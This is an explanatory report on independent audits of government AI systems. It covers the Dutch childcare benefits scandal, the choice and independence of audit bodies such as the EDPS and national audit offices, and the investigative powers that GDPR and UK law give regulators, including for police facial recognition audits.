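# Independent Audit of Government AI Systems: Mandates, Powers and Access to Models

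## What an independent audit of government AI is, and why agencies are not left to check themselves

In an independent audit of a government AI system, a body outside the agency that uses the system checks it against stated requirements and reports the result to others. Governments use AI to select benefit claims for checking, match faces, estimate whether an offender will reoffend and choose which firms to inspect. The number of such systems is growing. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) report in *Netherlands*, a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, that successive scans of the Dutch public administration found 74 AI applications in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024.

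Four parties matter in an audit of government AI. The agency is the public body that uses the system, such as a tax office. The vendor is the company that builds or supplies it, though some agencies build their own. The audit body is separate from both, and may be a data protection authority (the regulator that enforces the law on personal data), a national audit office or an inspectorate. The affected person is anyone the system scores, matches or sorts. INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, lists only three parties to a public audit in its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing*: the auditor, the responsible party and the intended users of the report, so the affected person is included, if at all, as one possible reader.

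A model is the formula, trained on data or written by hand, that turns inputs into a score, a label or text. An AI system is the model plus the software, data, settings and working procedures around it, including who sees the score and what happens to a claim while it waits. The difference matters to auditors because testing the model alone will miss failures that begin in data collection or in the way components fit together, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*.

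### The four parts of an audit

Definitions of an audit differ mainly in wording. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which presents a method for auditing AI projects, adopts a definition that requires independence, a specific target, explicit expectations and the aim of holding someone to account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns AI companies rather than governments, adds that the work must be systematic and based on evidence. Together, these definitions give an audit four parts: an object, criteria, evidence and a report.

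The object of an audit is whatever the auditor examines, which may be a model, a whole system or one use of one kind of data. The criteria are the requirements the object must meet. Some come from statute and some from professional standards. In January 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office, published criteria for government algorithms with *Understanding algorithms*. They fall under five headings: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls (such as access and back-ups) and ethics. Evidence can be documents, logs, test results or interviews. The audit report presents the findings to people outside the agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the report also state the scope, the reasoning, the conditions under which the conclusion holds and how much confidence it deserves.

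Vague criteria can undermine an audit even when its other parts are sound. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than others. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. The two sides reached opposite verdicts from the same data because they used different standards of fairness.

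An impact assessment differs from an independent audit because the agency writes it about its own system. It describes the risks and how the agency plans to address them, ideally before launch. EU data protection law requires one where the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. An auditor can use the assessment as evidence, but it contains no outside judgement. A vendor's own testing also lacks outside judgement, and it usually takes place before deployment, on benchmarks or held-back data, so it covers the model but not the office that will use it. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes an evaluation, which is the test that someone runs on a model, from an audit, which is the formal process in which that test takes place.

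### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Much of the European case for outside audit goes back to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch state pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks entitlement later. From about 2011, politicians pressed for a harder line on fraud, and the benefits office, then part of the Tax and Customs Administration, acted against whole groups of parents at once and reclaimed entire allowances over small errors. Around 10,000 families had to repay tens of thousands of euros after wrongful accusations of fraud, according to Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021). Hundreds of children were taken from their parents as a result, as NL Times reported in *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

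Part of the system was a risk classification model that the office's own staff built in 2013 and the office used from April 2013 to November 2019. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes the model. Staff trained it on thousands of past claims that had proved correct or incorrect, and from these it derived weights for several dozen indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and nursery. Each month it gave every claim or change awaiting a decision a score between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.05. Staff then checked the highest-scoring claims by hand, without knowing the score or the reason for it. Meanwhile the office held back the payment, or the increase the parent had asked for, and a new claimant could wait months.

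One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, and not holding it raised the score. The indicator counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch.

Several bodies each uncovered part of the affair. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 on several hundred families whose payments the office had stopped, and an advisory committee found institutional bias in November 2019. In 2020, journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws exposed a separate secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office black list flouted privacy rules for seven years, says watchdog*, 2021). That December a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), and the government resigned the following month. The committee's remit excluded risk profiles that used nationality, which fell to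 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' investigation began with a tip-off in April 2017 and illustrates the four parts of an audit. The object was the office's use of applicants' nationality, and the criteria were the lawfulness and fairness rules of data protection law. Evidence was slow to come. In July 2017 the head of the Tax Administration told the authority that the office held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select them for checks. The office's director did not concede until April 2019 that the first statement was wrong and the second incomplete. That month the authority's inspectors visited the office, questioned staff, examined the systems and demanded documents. They obtained scorecards that listed the model's indicators and the points for each. *De verwerking van de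 nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the authority's July 2020 report, uses the scorecards and training results to show that the citizenship indicator was in use from at least March 2016 until October 2018.

The authority accepted that the office needs nationality data to decide who is entitled to the allowance, but it objected to the crude yes-or-no indicator of Dutch citizenship. Foreigners who live lawfully in the Netherlands can also claim, so an indicator of lawful residence would have been more accurate and less intrusive. Using the citizenship indicator was unlawful because the office didn't need it. It was also discriminatory because it exposed non-Dutch applicants to more checks without objective justification.

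The fines followed on 25 November 2021, in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). They came to €2.75 million, which the authority imposed on the Minister of Finance:

| Breach | Period that the fine covers | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping second nationalities of Dutch citizens on file | January 2016 to June 2020 | €750,000 |
| Citizenship indicator in the risk model | March 2016 to October 2018 | €1,000,000 |
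| Use of nationality in searches for organised fraud | January 2016 to February 2019 | €1,000,000 |

The authority exceeded its usual maximum fine of €750,000 for the two discriminatory practices. It also counted the false statements of 2017 against the minister. In a second decision, in April 2022, it imposed fines of €3.7 million over the blacklist.

The algorithm was not the only cause of the scandal. According to the authority, staff received the 100 highest-scoring claims each month, or about 1,200 a year, while more than 540,000 households received the allowance annually. It is unclear how many of the ruined families first came to the office's notice this way. The state secretary acknowledged that single parents, people on low incomes and people without Dutch citizenship were overrepresented among the thousand highest scores, and that the same groups appear among the victims. But an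 audit of the model alone would have missed much of the harm, which came after selection, when the office lost documents or took months over a file, and when a strict law turned a small mistake into a large debt.

### Why the check has to come from outside

An agency that finds fault with its own AI system can lose money, reputation and a tool it relies on, and the managers who would have to report the fault are often those who approved the system. An agency can also check itself poorly without acting in bad faith. The benefits office evaluated its model for technical performance, case handling and yield. The state secretary conceded that the office properly examined the model's purpose and its output as a whole only in late 2019, for the outside advisory committee. The office adopted its own impact assessment of the model in March 2021, eight months after formally shutting the model down.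 Dutch agencies have also tended to rate their own AI systems as low risk.

Internal auditors can correct some of this, but their work seldom convinces outsiders. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) attributes this partly to organisations rarely sharing the results. For the United States, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes audit units inside agencies but considers them insufficient on their own, though necessary. It also proposes external checks by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress.

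Affected people are badly placed to check these systems themselves. A parent whose payment stopped in 2017 could not have learned that her citizenship had added to her score, because even the clerk handling her file did not know. She also could not easily have kept her data out of the model. The data protection authority stressed that most parents cannot afford childcare without the allowance and so have no real choice about what the state does with their information.

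That leaves the courts, which see one case at a time. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that Dutch administrative courts review the individual decision a citizen challenges. An agency's choice to use an algorithm does not count as a decision in this sense, so anyone who objects to the algorithm itself has to go to a civil court. Interest groups have done so, but only someone who already knows the system exists can bring a case. Judges also depend on what the agency tells them. The chairman of the country's highest general administrative court testified that it had long been unaware of the ruin the repayments caused, and said "we were told a different story than actually happened" (NL Times, *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal*, 2023). The parliamentary committee was harsher on the courts, concluding that they had helped keep the ruthless application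 of the law going for years.

### What can be said against it

Outside audits cost money and take time. More than three years passed between the first tip-off and the data protection authority's report, and another sixteen months before the fines. Computable reported that the authority had planned to announce a sanction by autumn 2020 but missed the date for lack of staff. By the time it fined the minister, the model had been out of use for two years. Audits also disrupt the agency's work. Officials who assemble files for an auditor are not deciding claims, and an agency that has to suspend a system during the audit may pay people late. The usual answer is to audit selectively. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* contrasts a chatbot that answers common questions with a system that decides on refusals of welfare benefits, and would reserve intensive central review for the second kind.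 That seems right, though someone has to identify which systems those are.

False assurance is the harder problem, because a weak audit may be worse than none if it reassures people who were right to worry. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of integrated AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and looked more like evaluations than formal audits. In the Dutch affair, a deputy ombudsman questioned the citizenship indicator as early as 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, he replied that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design, though they could be in practice. The office kept using the indicator for another five years. A letter also misled the data protection authority in 2017, and the authority made headway only once its inspectors could see the scorecards. Both episodes are evidence against audits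 that rely on the agency's word, and less clearly against auditing in general.

### Mandate, powers and access

An audit body needs three things to check an agency's claims independently. The first is a mandate, the law's definition of what it oversees. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens oversees the use of personal data, so it could condemn the citizenship indicator but could not rule on whether a family should lose its whole allowance over a small error.

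The second is powers, the legal means to demand documents, enter offices, question staff and impose penalties. The authority had all of these by 2019, but it could fine breaches of this kind only from 1 January 2016, so those in the model's first years went unpunished.

The third is access, meaning what the auditor gets to examine. This can range from a system's outputs to the inner workings of the model. Powers do not guarantee access. The Tax Administration said that it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013, but nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016, and the authority could not confirm the earlier use independently. The Tax Administration did own its model. When a vendor owns the model, the agency may have little to hand over, and the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in 2021 that suppliers' proprietary rights can make government dependent on those suppliers.

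## Choosing the body that audits and keeping it independent

Several outside bodies looked into the Dutch benefits office, and each could judge only part of what it had done. A government that wants outsiders to audit its AI systems has to choose a body whose mandate covers the questions it wants answered, and make sure that body can report unwelcome findings without being penalized.

### The candidates

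Most countries give the job of auditing government AI to an institution that already oversees the state, rather than creating a new body. The table shows the usual arrangement in the European Union, though individual countries depart from it.

| Audit body | What it may examine | Whom it answers to | Can it give orders? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Any use of personal data, by agency or vendor | No minister; courts review its decisions | Yes, up to a ban on using the data; not every country lets it fine public bodies | Systems without personal data; value for money |
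| Supreme audit institution | Spending, performance and legality across government | Usually parliament | Rarely; it recommends | Individual complaints; often the vendor |
| Sector inspectorate | The quality of work in one field, such as prisons or health care | Usually a minister | Depends on its statute | The same system in other fields; faults in its own minister's policy |
| Equality body | Discrimination | Its own board, often also parliament | In some countries; elsewhere it gives opinions or goes to court | Errors that hit every group alike |
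| Ombudsman | Poor administration, after a complaint or on its own initiative | Parliament | No | Vendors; faults that nobody notices |
| AI authority | Systems that an AI law covers | Varies; sometimes a ministry | Yes, including withdrawal of a system | Systems outside the law's risk categories; the decisions that officials base on a score |

A data protection authority has jurisdiction over most of the systems that can hurt people, because scoring a benefit claim or matching a face uses personal data. It has little authority over a model that selects bridges for inspection, or one that is lawful but useless. A national audit office can examine whether a system works and whether the state should have bought it, but an agency may ignore the findings if parliament does not follow up.

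An inspectorate knows its field better than either. Prison inspectors can tell what a guard will do with a risk score, while a data protection lawyer may not be able to. But the minister who runs the service is often also responsible for the inspectorate.

Ombudsmen depend on persuasion. In October 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed an inquiry about general-purpose AI models and energy consumption by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

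A new AI authority has a clear brief and can hire technical staff from the start, but it lacks the legal protection that older bodies have built up. Spain created an agency for AI supervision in 2023 and placed it under the ministry in charge of digital policy, which also promotes the use of AI.

For a government that must choose today, the data protection authority and the audit office are probably the strongest pair. The data protection authority can stop a system, the audit office can question its purpose and cost, and neither normally takes instructions from the minister whose agency uses it.

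### Tests of independence

INTOSAI, the association of national audit offices, set out most of the relevant tests in its 2007 Mexico Declaration, which calls for security of tenure, discretion over what to audit, freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and financial autonomy. The same tests can apply to any candidate in the table.

Appointment and dismissal come first because they affect everything the head of the body does afterwards. Governments often make the appointment themselves. In September 2026 Luxembourg's department for media, connectivity and digital policy announced the new head of the country's data protection authority, according to Chronicle.lu's *Government Appoints New President & Commissioner of CNPD* (2026). A government appointee can still be independent if they are hard to remove. Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term early by replacing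 the office with a new authority at the start of 2012, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this breached the office's independence. A renewable term creates subtler pressure, since the holder may want the goodwill of whoever decides on the renewal.

A government that controls an auditor's budget can weaken the auditor without disputing its findings. Someone has to fund the auditor, so a realistic test of independence is whether the funder also runs the systems under audit. A separate budget line voted on by parliament is safer than an allocation from a ministry.

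An audit body should also be able to choose its targets and open an audit without a complaint or anyone's permission. If it needs an agency's consent, it will mostly audit agencies with little to hide. Freedom to publish matters most for bodies that cannot give orders, because publicity is the only pressure they can apply. Some details of police methods or vendors' code may have to stay secret, but if the audited agency can veto the whole report, it controls the audit.

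Finally, the body should have no part in promoting or approving what it audits. An auditor that has recommended or certified a system criticises itself when it later finds fault. However, this test limits early advice, which can prevent harm. Ireland's Data Protection Commission gives advice through a supervision function. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of engagements on AI, including the resulting recommendations and what happens when supervision turns up evidence of noncompliance. Such evidence puts the regulator in an awkward position, because organisations will be less frank with an adviser who can punish them.

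### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is a difficult case for that last test because it has four roles. It is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, about 80 of them, including the Commission and the police agency Europol. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 added two more roles. As market surveillance authority, the EDPS enforces the Act against those institutions. As notified body, it tests and certifies their high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition before use. The EDPS also uses AI itself, so the Act binds it too. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the institution as Supervisor, set out the four roles for members of the European Parliament in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026).

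The EDPS's roles could conflict if, for example, it certified a face-matching system for the EU border agency and travellers later complained that the system misidentified people with dark skin. As market surveillance authority, the EDPS would have to investigate, and any serious fault it found would call into question its own decision to certify the system. As data protection authority, it might also have to decide whether the agency could lawfully match those faces at all.

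The EDPS has gone furthest in separating AI enforcement from data protection. In October 2024 it set up an AI unit, which Wiewiórowski describes as organisationally independent of the data protection staff, although some of its officers came from other units. It also labels its publications by role. Its plan for 2026 and 2027, *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026), carries a notice that the EDPS issued it as market surveillance authority and not as data protection authority. The National Law Review points out that the EDPS issued its guidance on managing AI risks as data protection authority.

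The Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request information from a market surveillance authority. The EDPS's list of these bodies for the EU institutions contains the European Ombudsman, the authority that oversees European political parties and the EDPS itself. One part of the EDPS may therefore formally request files from another. Wiewiórowski said that the EDPS was considering reforming its rules of procedure to govern such requests, partly because confidentiality limits what the two parts may share.

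The EDPS treats its own use of AI similarly. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a designated official represents it as a user of AI. In 2025 this official helped it answer an inquiry about banned practices and high-risk tools, which the EDPS had sent in its role as regulator. That year, as data protection authority, the EDPS also received a complaint about its own handling of personal data, and it gave its view as the accused party.

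As of March 2026, the EDPS had not yet separated certification from enforcement. It concedes that holding both roles "poses additional challenges" and promises procedures and, "when required", functional separation.

Whether these measures are enough depends on which roles are combined. Data protection and AI enforcement are fairly compatible. Both exist to find faults, so neither gives the EDPS a reason to hide what the other discovers. Certification is harder to combine with enforcement. Separate units can keep the official who signed a certificate out of the later investigation, but both units answer to the same Supervisor, whose reputation depends on the work of each. A different certifier would remove the conflict, but the EDPS cannot make that change alone because the Act assigns certification to it. The same conflict will arise in the member states, because the Act also gives national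 market surveillance authorities both roles for biometric systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities.

Self-supervision is weak in principle, though the stakes are lower. No other body enforces the AI Act against the EDPS, but the European Ombudsman offers a partial check. According to the EDPS's *2025 Annual Activity Report*, the Ombudsman opened three inquiries into the EDPS in 2025 and closed them without finding maladministration. A national authority could review the EDPS's own AI systems at little cost.

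The EDPS also has a mixed record on the other tests. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appointed Wiewiórowski for five years from December 2019. His term ended in December 2024, but the EDPS website still lists him as Supervisor. Ulrich Kelber (2026), a former German federal data protection commissioner, explains that the two institutions cannot agree on whether to reappoint Wiewiórowski or replace him, and argues that this damages an independent authority. Wiewiórowski is waiting for a decision from two of the institutions he oversees. German law limited Kelber's own time as caretaker to six months.

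There is no clear sign that the delay has made him timid. In 2025 the EDPS closed a long case over the Commission's use of Microsoft 365, after the Commission changed how it used the software and revised its contracts. But the EDPS also depends on the institutions it supervises for its daily work. The Commission and Parliament supply most of its computing, and in 2025 it secured early access to GPT@EC, the Commission's generative AI service, which it would have to supervise while using.

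The EDPS's style of supervision raises a further doubt. It promises an "open, cooperative and pro-innovation approach" and has launched a pilot sandbox, in which institutions try out AI systems with its guidance. Before the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, it asked the institutions to check their own systems for banned practices and report back, and none reported any. There may have been none, but the Dutch Tax Administration's false assurances in 2017 show that such replies prove little until somebody inspects the systems.

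### What twelve audit offices learned about readiness

National audit offices usually have more formal independence, so it matters whether they can do the technical work. The broadest recent evidence is *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the European association of supreme audit institutions. Israel's State Comptroller led the project, which ran from May 2024 to December 2025 and included the audit offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

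The offices chose nine topics by vote: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, digital maturity, government projects, human capital and language technology. They turned these into more than 92 questions with yes-or-no, numerical or descriptive answers. Each office gathered answers about its own country, and the project team grouped the descriptive answers under common terms to make them comparable.

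The auditors assessed readiness by checking whether governments had strategies, money, rules and skilled people for AI. They did not test models, so the results do not show whether a given benefits or policing system is accurate or fair.

All nine countries that responded (100%) reported a shortage of AI experts in industry, and seven of them also reported too few academic researchers. The summary states this more broadly, as every country lacking AI experts. Governments are probably no better supplied, since they recruit from the same pool and usually pay less. One country said that specialists in the AI Act expected more than a state salary.

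Other answers suggest how much work awaits an outside auditor:

- Only two of nine countries require developers of public AI systems to check for bias before launch, although six of eight have guidance on bias, discrimination and privacy.
- Fewer than half have a way to assess whether AI projects achieve what the government wanted.
- Of six countries that described how they measure success, five count productivity or savings and two count accuracy or error rates.

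Auditors in most of these countries will therefore find few earlier tests to verify and will have to produce the evidence themselves. The exact shares deserve little weight because the numbers are small and many of the answers came from the governments concerned. Even so, the gap between having principles and running tests is wide enough that the finding still holds.

The project also showed differences between the auditors. Some offices can audit both central government and local authorities, while Italy divides the work among regional chambers and Switzerland's answers concern the federal administration. Six offices had published national reports by March 2026, a seventh planned to, and publication by the other five was unconfirmed. EUROSAI does not give their reasons, but parliaments and the public can make little use of unpublished findings.

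### Staff and money

The EDPS's budget shows what a wider mandate costs. The 2025 budget, which also covered the secretariat of the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate, was €26.97 million, 11% more than in 2024. For 2026 the EDPS asked for 26 more posts and a 27% budget increase, largely because of the AI Act. It received 12 posts, five of them for the Board, along with five contract staff and a 13.7% increase.

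The Commission and the Council, which the EDPS supervises, made the cuts, so the institutions under audit helped decide how many auditors the EDPS would have. The EDPS attributes the cuts to savings across all EU institutions, and nothing suggests retaliation.

The EDPS's workload is growing faster than its staff. It counted around 186 AI systems in use or planned across the EU institutions in 2025. In its older role, it received 133 valid complaints that year, 23% more than in 2024, and concluded 79. Another 2,725 complaints fell outside its remit, up from 555. The EDPS attributes this rise partly to AI tools that send people to the wrong authority, but it must still answer each complaint. It also carried out six audits or visits, and at that rate it would need more than 13 years to reach every institution once.

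The Commission faces similar staffing pressure in its own AI enforcement. It and the national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). On that day the Commission gained powers to demand access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The unit examines companies' models rather than government systems, but it recruits from the same small pool of specialists that every other audit body needs.

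### One authority or several

The best argument for a single specialised authority is that technical staff are scarce. A team of ten data scientists can test a system properly, cover for absences and learn from one audit to the next, whereas ten regulators with one data scientist each can do little. A single authority also gives agencies and vendors one interpretation of the rules.

The case for several bodies is that each knows its own field and that others can step in if one is timid, short of money or wrong. Someone who has inspected prisons for years, for example, will notice when staff have stopped questioning a score. One regulator probably would not have uncovered the whole of the Dutch benefits affair. But dividing the work also has a drawback, because neither the parliamentary committee nor the data protection authority could judge both the nationality-based profiles and the repayments.

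Wiewiórowski notes that for high-risk systems in areas such as border management and justice, the EU's AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. A country that wants a single AI authority must therefore make it as independent as a data protection authority or have it share the work with a body that is.

The Netherlands chose to have several bodies supervise algorithms, with one coordinating them. In January 2023 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened a department to do this. The government planned to give it €1 million in the first year, rising to €3.6 million in 2026. The department collects signs of risk from other regulators, publishes regular overviews of AI and algorithm risks, and works with its counterparts to interpret the rules consistently.

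The other regulators kept their mandates and powers. In November 2024, the authority and the inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised the government to apply the same idea to the AI Act. Regulators that already check products such as medical devices would also check the AI inside them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would oversee most other high-risk uses, with exceptions for fields such as finance, and the two advisers would coordinate supervision overall.

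This division seems sensible, provided that the technical experts are not scattered as well. Testing a model takes much the same skills in a tax office as in a prison, so regulators can share testers while each keeps its own inspectors and power to decide. The European Data Protection Board already does something similar through a pool of experts that national authorities can draw on. The pool started nine projects in 2025, and the Board trained 50 people from 24 countries in AI and AI auditing that October. The EDPS has also proposed a forum, the Digital Clearinghouse 2.0, where the authorities that enforce different EU digital laws could align their policies and share legal interpretations.

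The Dutch coordinator has no authority over its partners. It can warn an inspectorate about a risky system, but it cannot make the inspectorate open an audit. Other regulators may also hesitate to pass on what an agency told them in confidence, because the coordinator can itself take action against that agency. A system that no regulator's mandate clearly covers could therefore appear in a risk overview and still go unexamined. A power to assign such a system to a named regulator, with a deadline for a public reply, would close most of that gap without merging any regulators.

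## Giving the body powers to investigate

Assigning a system to a regulator achieves little if nobody has to answer the regulator's questions. Data protection authorities in Europe already have broad powers to demand answers, and national audit offices have long had a right to see government records. But legislators wrote these powers with files and databases in mind. The laws often leave unclear whether the powers cover vendors, and they do not mention testing a model.

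### Four powers in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lists the supervisory authority's investigative powers in Article 58(1). These powers apply to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf.

Under the GDPR, an agency that scores benefit claims is a controller, and a vendor that hosts the system on its own servers is normally a processor. A vendor that delivers the software and never sees a claim is neither, so the authority cannot use Article 58 to question that vendor about the agency's use of the system. The authority could still investigate the vendor's use of any personal data to train the model.

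The first power in Article 58(1) is to order a controller or processor to provide information. For an AI system, that can include design documents, the list of indicators, logs and the results of earlier tests. The order works only if the information exists. An agency that has never measured its error rates for different ethnic groups can truthfully reply that it has no figures, and it could dispute an order to create them.

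The authority may also investigate through "data protection audits", a term the GDPR does not define. An auditor tests a model by giving it chosen inputs and examining the outputs. For a face-matching system, the inputs could be thousands of photographs of people whose identities the auditor already knows. An authority could reasonably argue that such tests are a normal part of auditing a statistical system, but an agency or vendor could contest this in court.

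The authority's powers to review certificates and to notify an organisation of a suspected breach add little for this purpose, but it can also obtain access to all personal data and other information it needs for its tasks. With the records that went into a model and the scores that came out, an authority can work out how often the system wrongly flagged each group without running the model. To learn what score a claimant would have received with a different nationality, however, somebody has to change the input and run the model again.

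Finally, the authority may enter premises and gain access to "any data processing equipment and means". This comes closest to a power to test, because it gives the auditor physical access to the machine. However, access to equipment does not clearly include permission to operate it, and if the vendor hosts the model elsewhere, the agency's office may have only a screen for using it. Entry must also follow national or EU procedural law, which may require a warrant. Recital 164, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164 UK GDPR*, lets member states adopt special rules on access to data and premises to protect professional secrecy.

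The EDPS (2019) has almost the same powers over the EU institutions. A separate 2016 EU directive, rather than the GDPR, covers police use of personal data to prevent or investigate crime. It requires member states to give the data protection authority access to personal data and the information it needs, but leaves the power to enter premises to national law.

### The UK's notices

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the Article 58 powers in its own version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), legally became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, though the press still uses the old name. In practice, the ICO compels answers through two kinds of written notice under the Data Protection Act 2018.

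Under *Part 6 Enforcement* (2018) of the Act, the ICO can demand information from any controller or processor by sending an information notice. If it suspects a breach of the main data protection rules or an offence under the Act, it can send a notice to any person, including a vendor that never handled the data. This power reaches further than Article 58. Knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer is a crime, which might have deterred the kind of false assurance that the Dutch Tax Administration gave in 2017. But the offence covers only answers to a formal notice, not misleading replies to an informal email.

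An assessment notice starts a compulsory audit. Under *Data Protection Act 2018, Section 146* (2018), it can require a controller or processor to let ICO staff enter premises, copy documents, examine equipment and observe the processing of personal data. It can also require explanations of what they find. The section does not expressly allow tests, so a police force could argue that ICO staff may watch an officer search for a suspect but may not submit a thousand test photographs.

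The ICO's power to compel an audit has limits. The recipient of a notice can appeal, and normally need not comply until the appeal ends. In urgent cases the ICO can cut the wait to 24 hours for a demand for information and seven days for an assessment, or less than seven days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. An assessment notice can require interviews only with willing staff. The ICO cannot demand an agency's communications with its lawyers about its data protection duties, and cannot send an assessment notice to the intelligence and security bodies.

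The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened these powers. Since 5 February 2026, its *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* has let the ICO require the audited organisation to commission and pay for a report on a specified matter from an approved expert. This is probably the UK's best route to a model test, because the specified matter could be the system's error rates for different ethnic groups. But the power binds only controllers and processors, so a vendor that is neither doesn't have to give the expert its model. That same month, the ICO said in its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) that it would soon also be able to compel witnesses to attend interviews.

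### An audit office's right to records

A supreme audit institution examines how public money is spent. In the UK, the National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office access to the documents he or she reasonably needs for a value-for-money examination, and to explanations from the people who hold them. The office does not have to suspect a breach first. It can see the contract for an AI system, the business case and the emails in which officials discussed the system's faults, even if the system uses no personal data.

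The right applies to documents that the examined body holds or controls. Auditors can get a vendor's internal test results if the contract lets the agency demand them. Otherwise they mostly cannot, although later rules opened some contractors' documents to the audit of accounts. A right to documents also does not clearly include a right to run a model, so an audit office that wants to run one will usually need the agency's cooperation.

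| Power | Binds the agency? | Binds the vendor? | Covers tests on a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: order for information | Yes | If controller or processor | No, only results that exist |
| GDPR: data protection audit | Yes | If controller or processor | Arguable |
| GDPR: access to data and necessary information | Yes | If controller or processor | Arguable; past inputs and outputs are covered |
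| GDPR: entry to premises and equipment | Yes | If controller or processor | Arguable |
| UK information notice | Yes | Yes, if the ICO suspects a breach or offence; otherwise if controller or processor | No |
| UK assessment notice | Yes | If controller or processor | Not expressly; inspection and observation only |
| UK report by an approved expert | Yes | If controller or processor | Probably, if the notice specifies tests |
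| UK audit office's access to documents | Yes | Mostly only through documents the agency controls | No |

### Systems that fall partly outside

These powers cover personal data or public money, so a harmful system can escape part of the scrutiny it needs. Suppose a vendor offers a police force a free trial of a model that predicts which streets will see burglaries. The vendor trained it on anonymous crime counts, and officers stop more people on the streets it selects. A data protection authority can examine the records of those stops, and an audit office can examine the cost of the patrols, but neither has a clear right to access the model. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act adds powers that depend on a system's risk category, but the gap remains for systems outside its categories.

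Face matching uses personal data, so data protection law applies. That law requires accuracy and fairness but doesn't set an acceptable error rate for a face-matching algorithm. In February 2026, the ICO responded to a proposal by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, to merge two existing bodies into a new regulator for police biometrics. The ICO conceded that data protection is "not well placed to address technical standards in isolation" and suggested that the new regulator could set technical standards and require independent tests.

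The ICO opposed putting all the oversight functions in one body. It has an interest in keeping its own role, but its concern that two regulators could give police forces contradictory rules is reasonable. It proposed more specific legislation, duties to consult and written agreements on who does what.

### The UK's police facial recognition audits

British police use facial recognition in three ways. With live facial recognition, cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted or missing people. A retrospective search compares an existing image, such as a still from a security camera, with a database. With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer uses a mobile device to photograph someone and check the picture on the spot.

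London's Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition in August 2016. The ICO investigated early trials, issued an opinion and supported the claimant in a court case against South Wales Police. It did not publish its first formal audit of the technology until August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*.

That audit covered South Wales Police and Gwent Police, and both agreed to it. The ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) describes a scope settled with the forces in advance. It included live facial recognition, which only South Wales used, and retrospective searches by both forces. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations. They also observed a pilot of operator-initiated searches, but because the pilot was new, they gave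 informal feedback instead of recommendations that the forces would have to accept or reject.

Both areas received the top overall rating, "high" assurance. The auditors found that South Wales could show where its watchlist images came from, and that the forces reviewed every retrospective search afterwards. The auditors made six recommendations on live recognition and eleven on retrospective searches. The weaknesses they listed publicly concerned retention periods, document versions and overdue policy reviews. For retrospective searches, 3% of the individual ratings were "limited" and 3% were "very limited", but the published summary does not identify what they were for.

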